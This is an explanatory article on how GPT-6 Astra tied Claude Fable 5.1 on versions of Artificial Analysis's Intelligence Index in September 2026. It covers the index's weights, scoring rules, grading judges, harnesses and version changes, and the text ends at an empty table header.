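# How GPT-6 Astra scored in Artificial Analysis's tests in September 2026

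## Artificial Analysis, its Intelligence Index and the two models

OpenAI's large language model GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in the September 2026 tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that measures AI models. Both scored 53 out of 100 on version 4.3 of the company's main measure, the Intelligence Index. Fable 5.1 had been ahead on the previous two versions. The company described the tie in *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) on September 9, six days after Astra's release.

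Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on models from many developers and publishes their scores, prices and speeds. VentureBeat described it as an independent benchmarking organization that developers and corporate buyers follow closely, in *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, is an investor in Artificial Analysis, as DeepLearning.AI disclosed in its article *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*.

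Artificial Analysis is independent, but it does work with developers. On September 1 Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote that it had supported Anthropic with a pre-release evaluation of Fable 5.1. It is less clear whether it also had early access to Astra. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an Intelligence Index score for the new model, so somebody had probably run the tests before the announcement. But OpenAI also notes that evaluations of its GPT models ran in its own research environment or through its API (the interface through which software sends requests to a model), so it is unclear who ran this one.

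### From test results to one number

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of about ten evaluations. An evaluation is a test set with its own tasks and its own scoring rule, and each one has a fixed weight. If a model scores s₁ on the first evaluation, s₂ on the second and so on, each on a scale of 0 to 100, and the weights are w₁, w₂ and so on, then

Index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where the weights add up to 1. In version 4.3, Artificial Analysis gives 30% of the weight to agents (long tasks that a model works through with tools), 30% to general abilities, 20% to coding and 20% to scientific reasoning.

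Two of the evaluations show how the total is calculated. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests how well models carry out tasks through a computer's command line and has a weight of 10%. AutomationBench-AA tests office workflows across simulated business applications and has a weight of 5%. Astra scored 59.1 on Terminal-Bench and 68.5 on AutomationBench-AA, which gives 0.10 × 59.1 + 0.05 × 68.5, or about 9.3 of its 53 points. A model that scored ten points lower on Terminal-Bench and twenty points higher on AutomationBench-AA would get the same 9.3 points, so two models with different strengths can have the same total.

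The total also depends on which evaluations are included and how hard they are, so a score means little without its version number. Fable 5.1 scored 66 on version 4.1.1 and 53 on version 4.3, although the model had not changed. Artificial Analysis also cautions that the index is mostly text and in English, and may not apply directly to every use.

Many of the evaluations use a scoring rule called pass@1, the share of tasks that a model gets right on its first attempt. Artificial Analysis often runs the whole test several times to even out chance and then pools the attempts:

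pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

Here k is the number of attempts across all runs, and each p is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a failed one. A model that solves a task in one run out of three therefore earns a third of the credit for it. Artificial Analysis runs each of Terminal-Bench 4.0's 66 tasks three times, for a total of 198 attempts. An attempt counts as correct only if it passes every check in the task's test suite. Astra's 59.1% corresponds to 117 successes.

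AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit for the share of a task's objectives that the model completed, but the task scores zero if the model broke a guardrail, a condition that was true at the start and had to stay true. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, enters the index twice, as accuracy with a weight of 10% and as 1 minus the hallucination rate with a weight of 5%. The hallucination rate is the share of the questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or an abstention. For AA-Omniscience and two other evaluations with open-ended answers, a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, compares each response with the reference answer. An OpenAI model is therefore grading OpenAI's work, though checking an answer against a key leaves much less room for favoritism than judging quality would.

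A language model produces only text, but many of these tasks require it to run code or edit files. The harness is the software that gives the model the task, then runs the commands the model writes and returns the results until the model submits its work or reaches a limit. Terminal-Bench 4.0 runs in a harness called mini-swe-agent, with at most 500 steps per attempt. For AA-Briefcase, a set of tasks from multi-week office projects, Artificial Analysis uses Stirrup, its own open-source harness, in a sandbox without internet access.

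Artificial Analysis uses the same harness for every model within an evaluation, but a different harness can give a different score. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it measured Astra at 59% in mini-swe-agent and 56% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. One might have expected Astra to score higher in Codex, and some of the three-point difference may be due to chance.

Scores also depend on the effort level, which sets how much a model reasons before it answers. Astra has five levels (low, medium, high, xhigh and max), and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives medium as the default. Astra scored its 53 at max. On the later version 5 of the index, it scored 43 at low, 52 at medium and 57 at max, so people who use the default setting get a model that scores a few points lower than the headline result. Artificial Analysis also tested Fable 5.1 at five settings, and it too scored its 53 at maximum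 effort.

Some of the tests are private, meaning the public cannot see the tasks or the answers. Developers train models on vast amounts of web text, from which a model can learn a published test's answers before anyone tests it. DeepLearning.AI pointed out in *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* that developers may also tune a model toward a familiar test, knowingly or not. Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the private share of the index's weight to 40% with version 4.2, on September 4, and version 4.3 raised it to 45%. That share consists of AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, both parts of AA-Omniscience, and CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems for which only the solutions are private. Public tests, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, make up the other 55%.

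### How an Elo rating becomes part of the index

A market analysis or a slide deck has no answer key, so Artificial Analysis uses pairwise comparisons for this kind of work. A judge, which is another language model, picks the better of two models' submissions for the same task. A statistical procedure then fits an Elo rating, as used in chess, to each model. The larger the gap between two ratings, the more likely the judge is to prefer the higher-rated model's work. On the conventional Elo scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to a chance of about 64%.

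The AA-Briefcase rating combines analytical quality, presentation and a rubric of pass-or-fail criteria. Judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compare submissions directly on the first two. Artificial Analysis chose this mixture of judges to reduce bias toward any one model family. To put the rubric on the same scale, it simulates matches between models and determines each winner by a fixed comparison of their rubric results.

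Elo ratings do not run from 0 to 100, so they cannot go straight into an average of percentages. The current rule for AA-Briefcase is

component = clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000)

where "clamp" means that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. A rating of 500 therefore gives 0, a rating of 1,500 gives 0.5 (50 on the index's scale) and a rating of 2,500 gives the maximum. The fixed point of the scale is GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, which at medium effort has a rating of 1,000 by definition. Since AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, 100 Elo points are worth 0.75 index points. Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating for the index when it adds the model, so that newcomers do not shift the scores of older models.

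This rule appears in the methodology for version 5.0.1, which dates from November. It very probably applied to the September tie too, because the version history since 4.3 lists no change to the conversion. The history does list new judges for AA-Briefcase and a new way of fitting the ratings, with the fixed point still at 1,000. If the rule did apply in September, Astra's lead of about 90 Elo points over OpenAI's previous model on AA-Briefcase accounted for roughly 0.7 of the 6 index points between them.

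The formula can't be assumed to apply to GDPval-AA, a test with tasks from 44 occupations and a weight of 10% in version 4.3. Artificial Analysis describes that rating as "frozen & scaled", which doesn't specify the numbers in the formula, and it has changed the scale more than once. In June Artificial Analysis (2026) set human performance at 1,000. On September 4 it re-anchored the scales of both GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, and later in the autumn it tied GDPval-AA to a DeepSeek model at 1,600. A model's Elo rating on GDPval-AA can't be inferred from its rating on AA-Briefcase, or the reverse.

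### Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on Tuesday, September 1, 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) and the announcement by AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud service. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model's technical and safety report, explains that Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) but different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 is more permissive and open only to people and organizations that Anthropic has vetted.

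GPT-6 Astra followed on September 3. OpenAI gave it to a limited set of organizations first and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and API customers over the following days. Its list price is the same as Fable 5.1's, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes).

Artificial Analysis treats GPT-5.6 Sol as Astra's predecessor and measures Astra's progress against it. On July 18, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) argued in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that competition from Sol had forced Anthropic to keep the earlier Fable 5 in its subscription plans.

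### What "max with fallback" means

Fable 5.1's score of 53 is labelled "max with fallback". Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* uses a longer name for this setting, "Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Default Fallback". Another Claude model answers some of the requests that Fable declines.

Safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check what Fable 5.1 reads and writes for forbidden content. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says they cover offensive cybersecurity, much of the biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses, attempts to copy the model by extracting its reasoning, and a narrow set of tasks in building other frontier language models. Anthropic deliberately keeps the classifiers broad, so they also catch harmless requests. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 5 can answer in Fable's place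 if the subject is biology or chemistry, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 can if it is offensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose Opus 5 for biology because it is a capable model but less able to help a malicious user.

In Anthropic's own apps the switch happens automatically unless the user turns it off. Developers who use the API have to ask for it, or they get a refusal. Artificial Analysis chose the "default" option, which Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes. The API sends the declined request to the model that Anthropic recommends for that category of refusal. If Anthropic recommends none, as with requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning, the refusal stands. Only a classifier's refusal triggers the switch, not an overloaded server, a rate limit or a question that is too hard for Fable.

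For about an hour after a switch, the API sends further requests in the same conversation straight to the model that took over. One flagged request in a long, multi-step task can therefore result in Opus doing much of the remaining work.

In the evaluation that Artificial Analysis published on September 1, the fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, put the fallback share for the earlier Fable 5 at roughly 8% of the index's tasks. Tokens and tasks are different units, so the two figures do not show that the rate halved.

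A tester can also count every answer that needed the fallback as a failure. Vals AI, another evaluation company, calculated scores both ways in *Claude Fable 5.1*. The stricter count lowered Fable 5.1's score from 67.87% to 66.85% on Vals AI's own general index, from 85.02% to 79.03% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an earlier edition of the command-line test, and from 22.90% to 10.69% on SRE Bench, where about three quarters of the tasks needed the fallback. If 4% of tokens is a fair guide, the Intelligence Index seems closer to Vals AI's index than to SRE Bench in this respect. Still, the 53 is a score for Fable 5.1 with Opus as the fallback, which is what a customer gets with the fallback switched on, and it is probably a little higher than Fable would score alone.

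Astra's score of 53 has no such label. Astra also has safety checks, which stop a task in the API if it triggers them. Artificial Analysis says that blocked questions may lower a model's score, but considers the effect immaterial.

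## September 3: first results on version 4.1.1

On September 3, the day of its release, GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the same score. Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 66 two days earlier, the highest score Artificial Analysis had measured up to then.

In its launch post, OpenAI listed the same results to one decimal place, as 61.2 for Astra, 60.9 for Sol and 65.7 for Fable 5.1. Astra was therefore 4.5 points behind Fable 5.1 and 0.3 ahead of Sol. Two other Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 (63.1) and the older Claude Fable 5 (62.1), also scored higher than Astra.

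Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 also scored higher than Astra, but only at max effort, a setting that only Meta's partners could use at the time. According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), published the day before Astra's release, the model scored 62 at max and 61 at xhigh, the generally available setting. Astra also scored 61, as did Sol, Grok 4.6 and Opus 5 at high effort. Fable 5.1 was well ahead of Astra even at xhigh, with 65.

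Astra's gain over Sol was almost zero, much smaller than Sol's gain over GPT-5.5. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a score of 55 on version 4.1. That version and 4.1.1 are not strictly comparable, but the update moved most models by less than a point, so Sol had probably improved on GPT-5.5 by about six points.

### What version 4.1.1 contained

Version 4.1.1 had nine evaluations in four categories. The weights date from version 4.1, with which Artificial Analysis shifted the index toward agents.

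| Category | Evaluation | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents (34%) | GDPval-AA v2 | Work tasks from 44 occupations | 20% |
| | τ³-Banking | Customer service at a simulated bank | 14% |
| Coding (24%) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 16% |
| | SciCode | Programming problems from scientific research | 8% |
| Scientific Reasoning (24%) | Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions from many academic fields | 12% |
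| | GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics | 6% |
| | CritPt | Research-level physics problems | 6% |
| General (18%) | AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge (8% for accuracy, 4% for avoiding hallucination) | 12% |
| | AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 6% |

Artificial Analysis (2026) updated to version 4.1.1 on August 6. It adopted a newer edition of τ³-Banking and made GPT-5.6 Luna the grader for Humanity's Last Exam, AA-LCR and AA-Omniscience, each of which a different model had graded before. It chose Luna because the model's verdicts agreed well with human judgment. Scores rose slightly overall, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. A minor update can therefore change a model's score by several times the 0.3 points that separated Astra from Sol.

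### Why Astra only matched Sol

Astra was better than Sol on some evaluations and worse on others. It did much better on AA-Omniscience, where Artificial Analysis on September 9 put the fall in the hallucination rate at 41 percentage points and the rise in accuracy at 4. With the weights in the table, the effect on the index was

0.04 × 41 + 0.08 × 4 = 1.96 points

The whole index rose by only 0.3 points. If the differences were the same on release day, Astra must have lost about 1.7 points on the other evaluations combined. GDPval-AA v2 probably accounts for some of that loss. It had the largest weight of any evaluation, and Artificial Analysis reported in the same article that Astra's rating there was about 45 Elo points below Sol's.

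Fable 5.1 led the index because, as of September 1, it held the highest scores that Artificial Analysis had measured on GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1, Humanity's Last Exam, SciCode and the accuracy part of AA-Omniscience. Together these made up 64% of the index. Some of the margins were narrow, and on GDPval-AA v2 its lead over Opus 5 was within the confidence interval.

Two of the evaluations also left little room for higher scores. Fable 5.1 had scored 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI measured Astra at 96.0%, Sol at 94.6% and Fable 5.1 at 93.7%. A perfect score on GPQA Diamond, instead of 96%, would have raised Astra's index score by only 0.24 points. A new model can be considerably better than the old one at command-line work or graduate science and still score only slightly higher on tests like these.

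### τ³-Banking

τ³-Banking had plenty of room at the top. It comes from Sierra, a company that builds AI agents for customer service. The tested model plays a support agent at a bank and chats with a customer, whom another language model simulates. It has to find out what the customer wants, look up the relevant rules in the bank's documents and use software tools to make the right changes to the customer's account. This can go wrong in many places. The model may miss a rule, misunderstand the customer or make a change that the rules forbid.

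Grading such conversations is also difficult, partly because a model can make a mistake, recover and still finish the job correctly. The earlier edition of the test sometimes graded these cases wrongly. The edition that Artificial Analysis installed in August fixed the errors.

τ³-Banking had entered the index only in June, when Artificial Analysis replaced an older Sierra test about telecom support. The company wanted harder and more realistic tasks that would separate the leading models better. They certainly were harder. In early September the best score was 52%, from Muse Spark 1.3 at max effort.

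The models also ranked quite differently on this test than on the whole index. Qwen3.8 Max and Grok 4.6 scored 51%, and GLM-5.3 scored 50%. Fable 5.1, the overall leader, scored 47%, the same as GLM-5.3-Flash. This may mean that customer service requires skills the other tests don't measure, or that the test was noisy.

The test made up 14% of the index, so it could change the order of models with similar scores. Muse Spark 1.3 scored five percentage points higher on it at max than at xhigh, which added 0.7 points to its index score. The two settings were only about one index point apart overall. Without those 0.7 points, Muse Spark might not have finished ahead of Astra. Fable 5.1 scored nine percentage points higher on the test than Fable 5, which added about 1.3 index points, a third of its total gain.

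Within a week of Astra's release, Artificial Analysis had dropped τ³-Banking from the index.

### OpenAI's launch claims

OpenAI introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". "Aligned" roughly means that the model does what its users intend and stays within the limits they set. As evidence of intelligence, OpenAI led its announcement with scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. It also reported 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks.

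None of these tests was part of the Intelligence Index. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems, and version 4.1.1 had no evaluation devoted to mathematics. Astra's exact score was 97.6%, compared with 87.8% for Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for Sol.

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Astra scored 99.9%, compared with 30.2% for Opus 5 and 17.8% for Sol in OpenAI's table, but much of that gap depends on the harness. According to the news site EconoTimes (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured 62.7% at maximum effort in its own standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter". OpenAI says in a footnote that its harness changes two settings to match real use better, and adds that the changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. Even 62.7% is about twice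 the score listed for Opus 5.

OpenAI's table has 17 rows with scores for both Astra and Fable 5.1, and Astra is ahead in 15 of them. The exceptions are the Intelligence Index and Humanity's Last Exam with tools; on the latter, Astra scored 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. These results support the claim that Astra is the most intelligent model, though OpenAI chose which tests to publish and the conditions were not always equal. On FrontierCode, a programming test that accounts for two of the 15 rows, Astra ran with an extra instruction on how to write clean code, similar to the one it gets in Codex. OpenAI says it did not optimize this instruction for the test.

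The table does not include GDPval, the set of professional tasks from which Artificial Analysis built GDPval-AA. EconoTimes pointed out that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, even though the test is OpenAI's own. GDPval-AA made up a fifth of the index.

The table shows big gains over Sol on newer tests. Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with Sol's 37.3%, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, compared with Sol's 18.1%. Neither gain counted toward the 61, because version 4.1.1 used the older Terminal-Bench 2.1 and had no counterpart to AutomationBench. Both tests were in the index by the time of the tie.

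A different selection of tests can also change which model comes first. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Astra leads that index with 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164 and Sol at 162, as Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. These scores are on a different scale from the 61 and 66, so only the order of the models can be compared. On Epoch's mathematics tests alone, Astra set a record of 170. On its software engineering tests, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. It seems that Astra was stronger at mathematics in early September, and that which model ranked as "most intelligent" depended on how much weight the average gave to mathematics.

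### The first reactions and the rewritten article

Much of the launch coverage was about OpenAI's bigger claims. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had welcomed journalists to the "AGI era" at a press briefing. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. In a second article on September 4, The Next Web (2026) noted that this claim had taken most of the attention.

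The French trade magazine LeMagIT (2026) said in a September 4 headline that independent evaluators were tempering OpenAI's claims. It wrote that neither Artificial Analysis nor Vals AI had found a major advance. LeMagIT credited Astra with strong results in agentic programming and far fewer hallucinations, but thought that the higher price and concerns about cybersecurity overshadowed them.

That was a reasonable reading of the index that day, since Sol had also scored 61, but it is harder to defend as a judgment of the whole model, given the gains on FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench 4.0.

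OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reproduced Artificial Analysis's release-day summary. In it, Artificial Analysis reported that Astra performed about as well as Sol on the Intelligence Index and used fewer tokens, but that its higher prices outweighed the saving. The company was more positive about Astra's results on the Coding Agent Index, its separate measure for coding products, though Astra again trailed Fable 5.1, 67 to 70.

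Artificial Analysis later rewrote the article with that summary at the same web address and dated it September 9. The new text reports the tie with Fable 5.1 and doesn't mention the original score of 61. Early links to the release-day result therefore now lead to a different one, which can make LeMagIT's article look mistaken. The original score is still in OpenAI's launch post, where the Intelligence Index row is labeled version 4.1.1.

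## September 4: version 4.2 adds long projects and long documents

On September 4, one day after Astra's score of 61 came out, Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.2 of the Intelligence Index. Astra rose from fifth place to second, behind Fable 5.1, which stayed first. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol grew from 0.3 points on version 4.1.1 to 4 points. The models had not changed, so these differences came from new tests, new weighting and some repairs to the grading.

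The text of the announcement gives the ranking and Astra's gain over Sol, but not the overall scores. The next developers after Anthropic and OpenAI were Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), Z.AI and Google.

### What changed and why

Version 4.2 added two evaluations and removed one. AA-Briefcase consists of tasks from long office projects, and GDP.pdf tests how well models answer questions about long professional documents. GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions, left the index. Artificial Analysis also changed the weight of every evaluation it kept:

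| Evaluation | Weight in 4.1.1 | Weight in 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | – | 15% |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 20% | 10% |
| τ³-Banking | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16% | 10% |
| SciCode | 8% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 8% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding hallucination | 4% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | – | 10% |
| AA-LCR | 6% | 5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 10% |
| CritPt | 6% | 10% |
| GPQA Diamond | 6% | – |

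Artificial Analysis had been working on version 5 for months and released parts of it early. It said it had held back updates to keep the index stable during the recent run of major launches, but that models were now improving too fast to wait. It wanted tasks closer to real work, and more private tests to make the index harder for developers to game. Some users objected that the update came one day after Astra's launch.

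Version 4.2 removed GPQA Diamond because the best models were getting nearly every question right. Experts with PhDs average 65% on its 198 questions, and skilled non-experts average 34% even with access to the web. Astra scored 96% in OpenAI's own test, missing about eight questions.

The swap also lowered the totals. Astra scored 96% on GPQA Diamond, which contributed about 5.8 points to its total of 61. GDP.pdf has a larger weight but contributed 3.3 points on version 4.2, because Astra passed only a third of its attempts at that test.

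The private share rose to 40%, made up of AA-Briefcase (15%), AA-Omniscience (15%) and CritPt (10%). In version 4.1.1, AA-Omniscience and CritPt together made up 18%. The 40% figure slightly overstates the private share because it counts all of AA-Omniscience, although 600 of its 6,000 questions were public at the time.

Two of the repairs affected older tests. Artificial Analysis corrected errors and ambiguities in the answer key for AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents. It also raised SciCode's time limit for running a model's program from 60 to 300 seconds, because some correct programs had failed for running too slowly.

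### Where Astra's four points came from

The two new tests account for only about a quarter of Astra's 4-point lead over Sol. Astra was about 85 Elo points ahead of Sol on AA-Briefcase, which adds 0.64 index points to the lead if the later conversion rule already applied. Its lead of 5 percentage points on GDP.pdf adds another 0.50.

AA-Omniscience matters more. With the new weights, Astra's lower hallucination rate and higher accuracy are worth

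0.05 × 41 + 0.10 × 4 = 2.45 points

which is half a point more than the same difference was worth on version 4.1.1. Together, AA-Omniscience and the two new tests account for about 3.6 of the 4 points.

The remaining 0.4 points come from the seven other evaluations. On version 4.1.1, the tests other than AA-Omniscience had put Astra about 1.7 points behind Sol. GDPval-AA probably explains much of the change, since Astra did worse than Sol on it and version 4.2 halved its weight. The calculation is rough because the 4-point figure is rounded. Still, Astra seems to have gained at least as much from the new weights on old tests as from the new tests.

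### An AA-Briefcase task from start to finish

AA-Briefcase was new to the index, but Artificial Analysis had launched it as a separate test in June. It has 91 tasks across four simulated projects in data science, product management, banking operations and strategy for heavy industry. Each project lasts several weeks, with up to five tasks a week. The model has to produce what an employee would hand in, such as a spreadsheet, a presentation or a memo.

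These four projects are private. A fifth is public and shows how the test works, but it doesn't count toward the results. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* presents it as a due diligence project, the research a buyer does before acquiring a company. In one task, the model has to write an overview of New Zealand's shell egg market. The source files include an interview with an industry expert and the deal team's Slack messages.

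The model starts with a description of the task, an overview of the project and two folders of files. One folder holds material for the whole project and the other holds the documents for that week. The private projects contain thousands of files, including emails, board papers, spreadsheets and market research. Some are real, some are altered and some are invented. As in a real office, much of the material is irrelevant to the task.

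The model works in the sandbox, a Linux computer without internet access. It has a tool for running commands and code, and another for looking at images if it can process them. It might search the Slack messages for sales figures, read the interview, calculate the size of the market and then write the report. It can't ask anyone what an unclear instruction means, so it has to make an assumption and mention it when it submits the work.

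A model has up to 500 turns per task, and each turn is typically one command and its result. When it finishes, it submits a short summary and a list of files to hand in. Files not on the list aren't graded. It can also give up, but its instructions allow that only if the task is impossible, not merely difficult.

Every task is a separate run, even within the same project, so the model doesn't see its own earlier work. In later weeks it may instead get reference versions of the earlier documents, which are the same for every model. This makes the comparison fairer, because one early mistake can't ruin a whole project. But AA-Briefcase therefore doesn't test whether a model can keep a project on track for several weeks, although the tasks come from projects of that length.

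Grading begins with the rubric. One check for the egg report, in Artificial Analysis' *AA Briefcase Lite*, requires the report to divide the market into four sales channels and give a figure for each. The figure for grocery stores must fall within an accepted range. A report that combines food service and industrial buyers fails the whole check, even if its other numbers are right.

A language model judges these checks. It receives the task, the check and the submission, but not the source files. It can compare a number with the range in the rubric, but it can't open a cited interview to confirm that the expert said what the report claims. For citations, Artificial Analysis instructs it to assess only whether they are present, specific and well formed. A false citation can therefore pass if no check covers the claim itself.

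The paired comparisons come next, one on the depth and support of the analysis and one on how professional the work looks. A judge can declare a tie. Each comparison goes to one of the three judge models rather than to a vote, and the system spreads the comparisons evenly among them. A single verdict may reflect one judge's preferences, but that matters less over many comparisons.

When the test launched in June, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks, or about three, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria.

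### Better analysis, weaker presentation

Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 led AA-Briefcase on September 4, followed by Astra and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Artificial Analysis put Astra's gain over Sol at about 85 Elo points that day and at about 90 on September 9. The difference matters little, because both figures are approximate and five Elo points are worth only 0.04 points on the index.

On the conventional Elo scale, a lead of 85 to 90 points means that Astra would beat Sol in about 62% of matches. The lead is too large to be noise. In early December, the leaderboard rated Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 1,669 and its Opus 5 at 1,653, each with a margin of error of about 8 points. These ratings come from a later version of the test, so they can't be compared directly with the September figures, but they give an idea of the test's precision.

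Astra improved in the areas where Sol had been weak. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Sol had the highest presentation rating of any model and produced the most attractive slides and spreadsheets, but that its content was weaker. Sol passed 42% of the rubric checks, compared with 56% for Fable 5, and was also well behind in analytical quality.

Artificial Analysis reported on September 9 that Astra did significantly better than Sol on both the rubric and analytical quality. Sol still had the highest presentation rating of any model, so someone who cares most about how a slide deck looks might well prefer the older model. Astra is probably the better choice for most office work, since a wrong market figure does more damage than a plain layout.

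### GDP.pdf

GDP.pdf comes from Surge AI, a company that produces training and test data for AI developers. It has 100 tasks in ten professional fields, based on documents totaling 4,592 pages. Working professionals wrote the questions, and Surge AI kept a question only if at least two leading models had failed it in a way that mattered. Low scores are therefore partly a result of this selection.

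One task is about an insurance claim for hail damage. Surge AI reported that models placed the house inside the storm's hail zone, although the map showed it outside, and missed visible damage in the photographs. The models presented these conclusions confidently in a neat table.

Unlike AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf gives the model no tools and only one chance to answer. The model receives the question, the text of every page and, if it can process images, pictures of the pages. The pictures matter for maps, charts and floor plans, which lose most of their meaning as plain text.

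An answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion for its task. There are 1,275 criteria in total, or about 13 per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna judges one criterion at a time, without seeing the document or being told which model wrote the answer.

Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* includes a medical question about which subtypes of Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a group of inherited connective tissue disorders, are linked to mutations in a certain gene. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly gave the main subtype, its genetic cause and its symptoms. But it also listed a related condition as a separate subtype, which one of the 11 criteria ruled out. It met the other 10 criteria but got no credit.

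A model can therefore score low on GDP.pdf with answers that are mostly correct. Surge AI reported that in its own tests, GPT-5.5 fully passed 25% of the tasks but met 77% of the criteria on average. If it had a 77% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would fully pass a task with 13 criteria only about 3% of the time. The actual rate was much higher, so the mistakes must have been concentrated in certain tasks.

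These results can't be compared with those in the index. Surge AI uses a different judge and sends the original PDF to each developer's document reader, while Artificial Analysis extracts the text itself so that every model gets the same input.

On version 4.2, Astra led GDP.pdf with 33.2%, ahead of Sol at 28.2% and Fable 5.1 at 26.2%. Each model attempts every task five times, for a total of 500 attempts. Astra passed 166, Sol 141 and Fable 5.1 131. The ten-attempt gap between Sol and Fable 5.1 could easily be luck. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is more convincing and was worth 0.7 index points. Fable 5.1 would have needed a lead of about 93 Elo points on AA-Briefcase to offset it.

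### Why the GDP.pdf scores later fell

Five days later, Artificial Analysis gave lower GDP.pdf scores for both models, with Astra at 31% instead of 33.2% and Sol at 27% instead of 28.2%. These differences are too large to be due to rounding. They amount to about 11 fewer successful attempts for Astra, which previously had 166, and about 6 fewer for Sol, which had 141.

Version 4.3 came in between and changed how GDP.pdf handles page images. Developers limit the size and number of images a model can receive in one request, and Artificial Analysis began shrinking images in more cases to fit those limits. The version history lists no other change to GDP.pdf at that point, so the company very likely reran the test because of this one.

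It is less clear that the new image handling caused the lower scores. Seeing more of the pages should, if anything, help a model. Some pages that had previously arrived at full size may have become smaller and harder to read, but Artificial Analysis did not give a cause. Chance could well explain the drop too. With 500 attempts and a pass rate of around 30%, each run has a standard error of up to two percentage points, so a second run could score this much lower without any change to the test. The drop lowered the index by only about 0.2 points for Astra and 0.1 for Sol.

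## Version 4.3: the tie at 53

Artificial Analysis released version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index on September 7, 2026, three days after version 4.2. Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 53, two days before the article that reported the tie in its headline. The announcement is undated, but Artificial Analysis posted nearly the same text on X, and the post's ID number, which encodes the time of posting, gives a date of September 7.

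| Date | Version | GPT-6 Astra (max) | Claude Fable 5.1 (max with fallback) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1 (Fable 5.1) and September 3 (Astra) | 4.1.1 | 61 | 66 |
| September 4 | 4.2 | Second place | First place |
| September 7 | 4.3 | 53 | 53 |

Claude Opus 5 came next with 51, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 50, Muse Spark 1.3 with 48 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 47. The best models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, were GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, both at 44. Astra's lead over Sol had grown again, from 4 points to 6.

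Astra still scored 53 on version 4.3.2, a smaller update later in September, according to Artificial Analysis's page on the model. It scored 52 at the xhigh setting, 51 at high, 50 at medium and 46 at low. At medium, the default, it scored three points below the 53 that tied with Fable 5.1.

### The weights

Version 4.3 replaced two of version 4.2's evaluations and kept all the weights the same. Terminal-Bench 4.0 replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 10% of the weight, and AutomationBench-AA replaced τ³-Banking, with 5%.

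| Category | Evaluation | Weight | Private tasks or answers |
|---|---|---|---|
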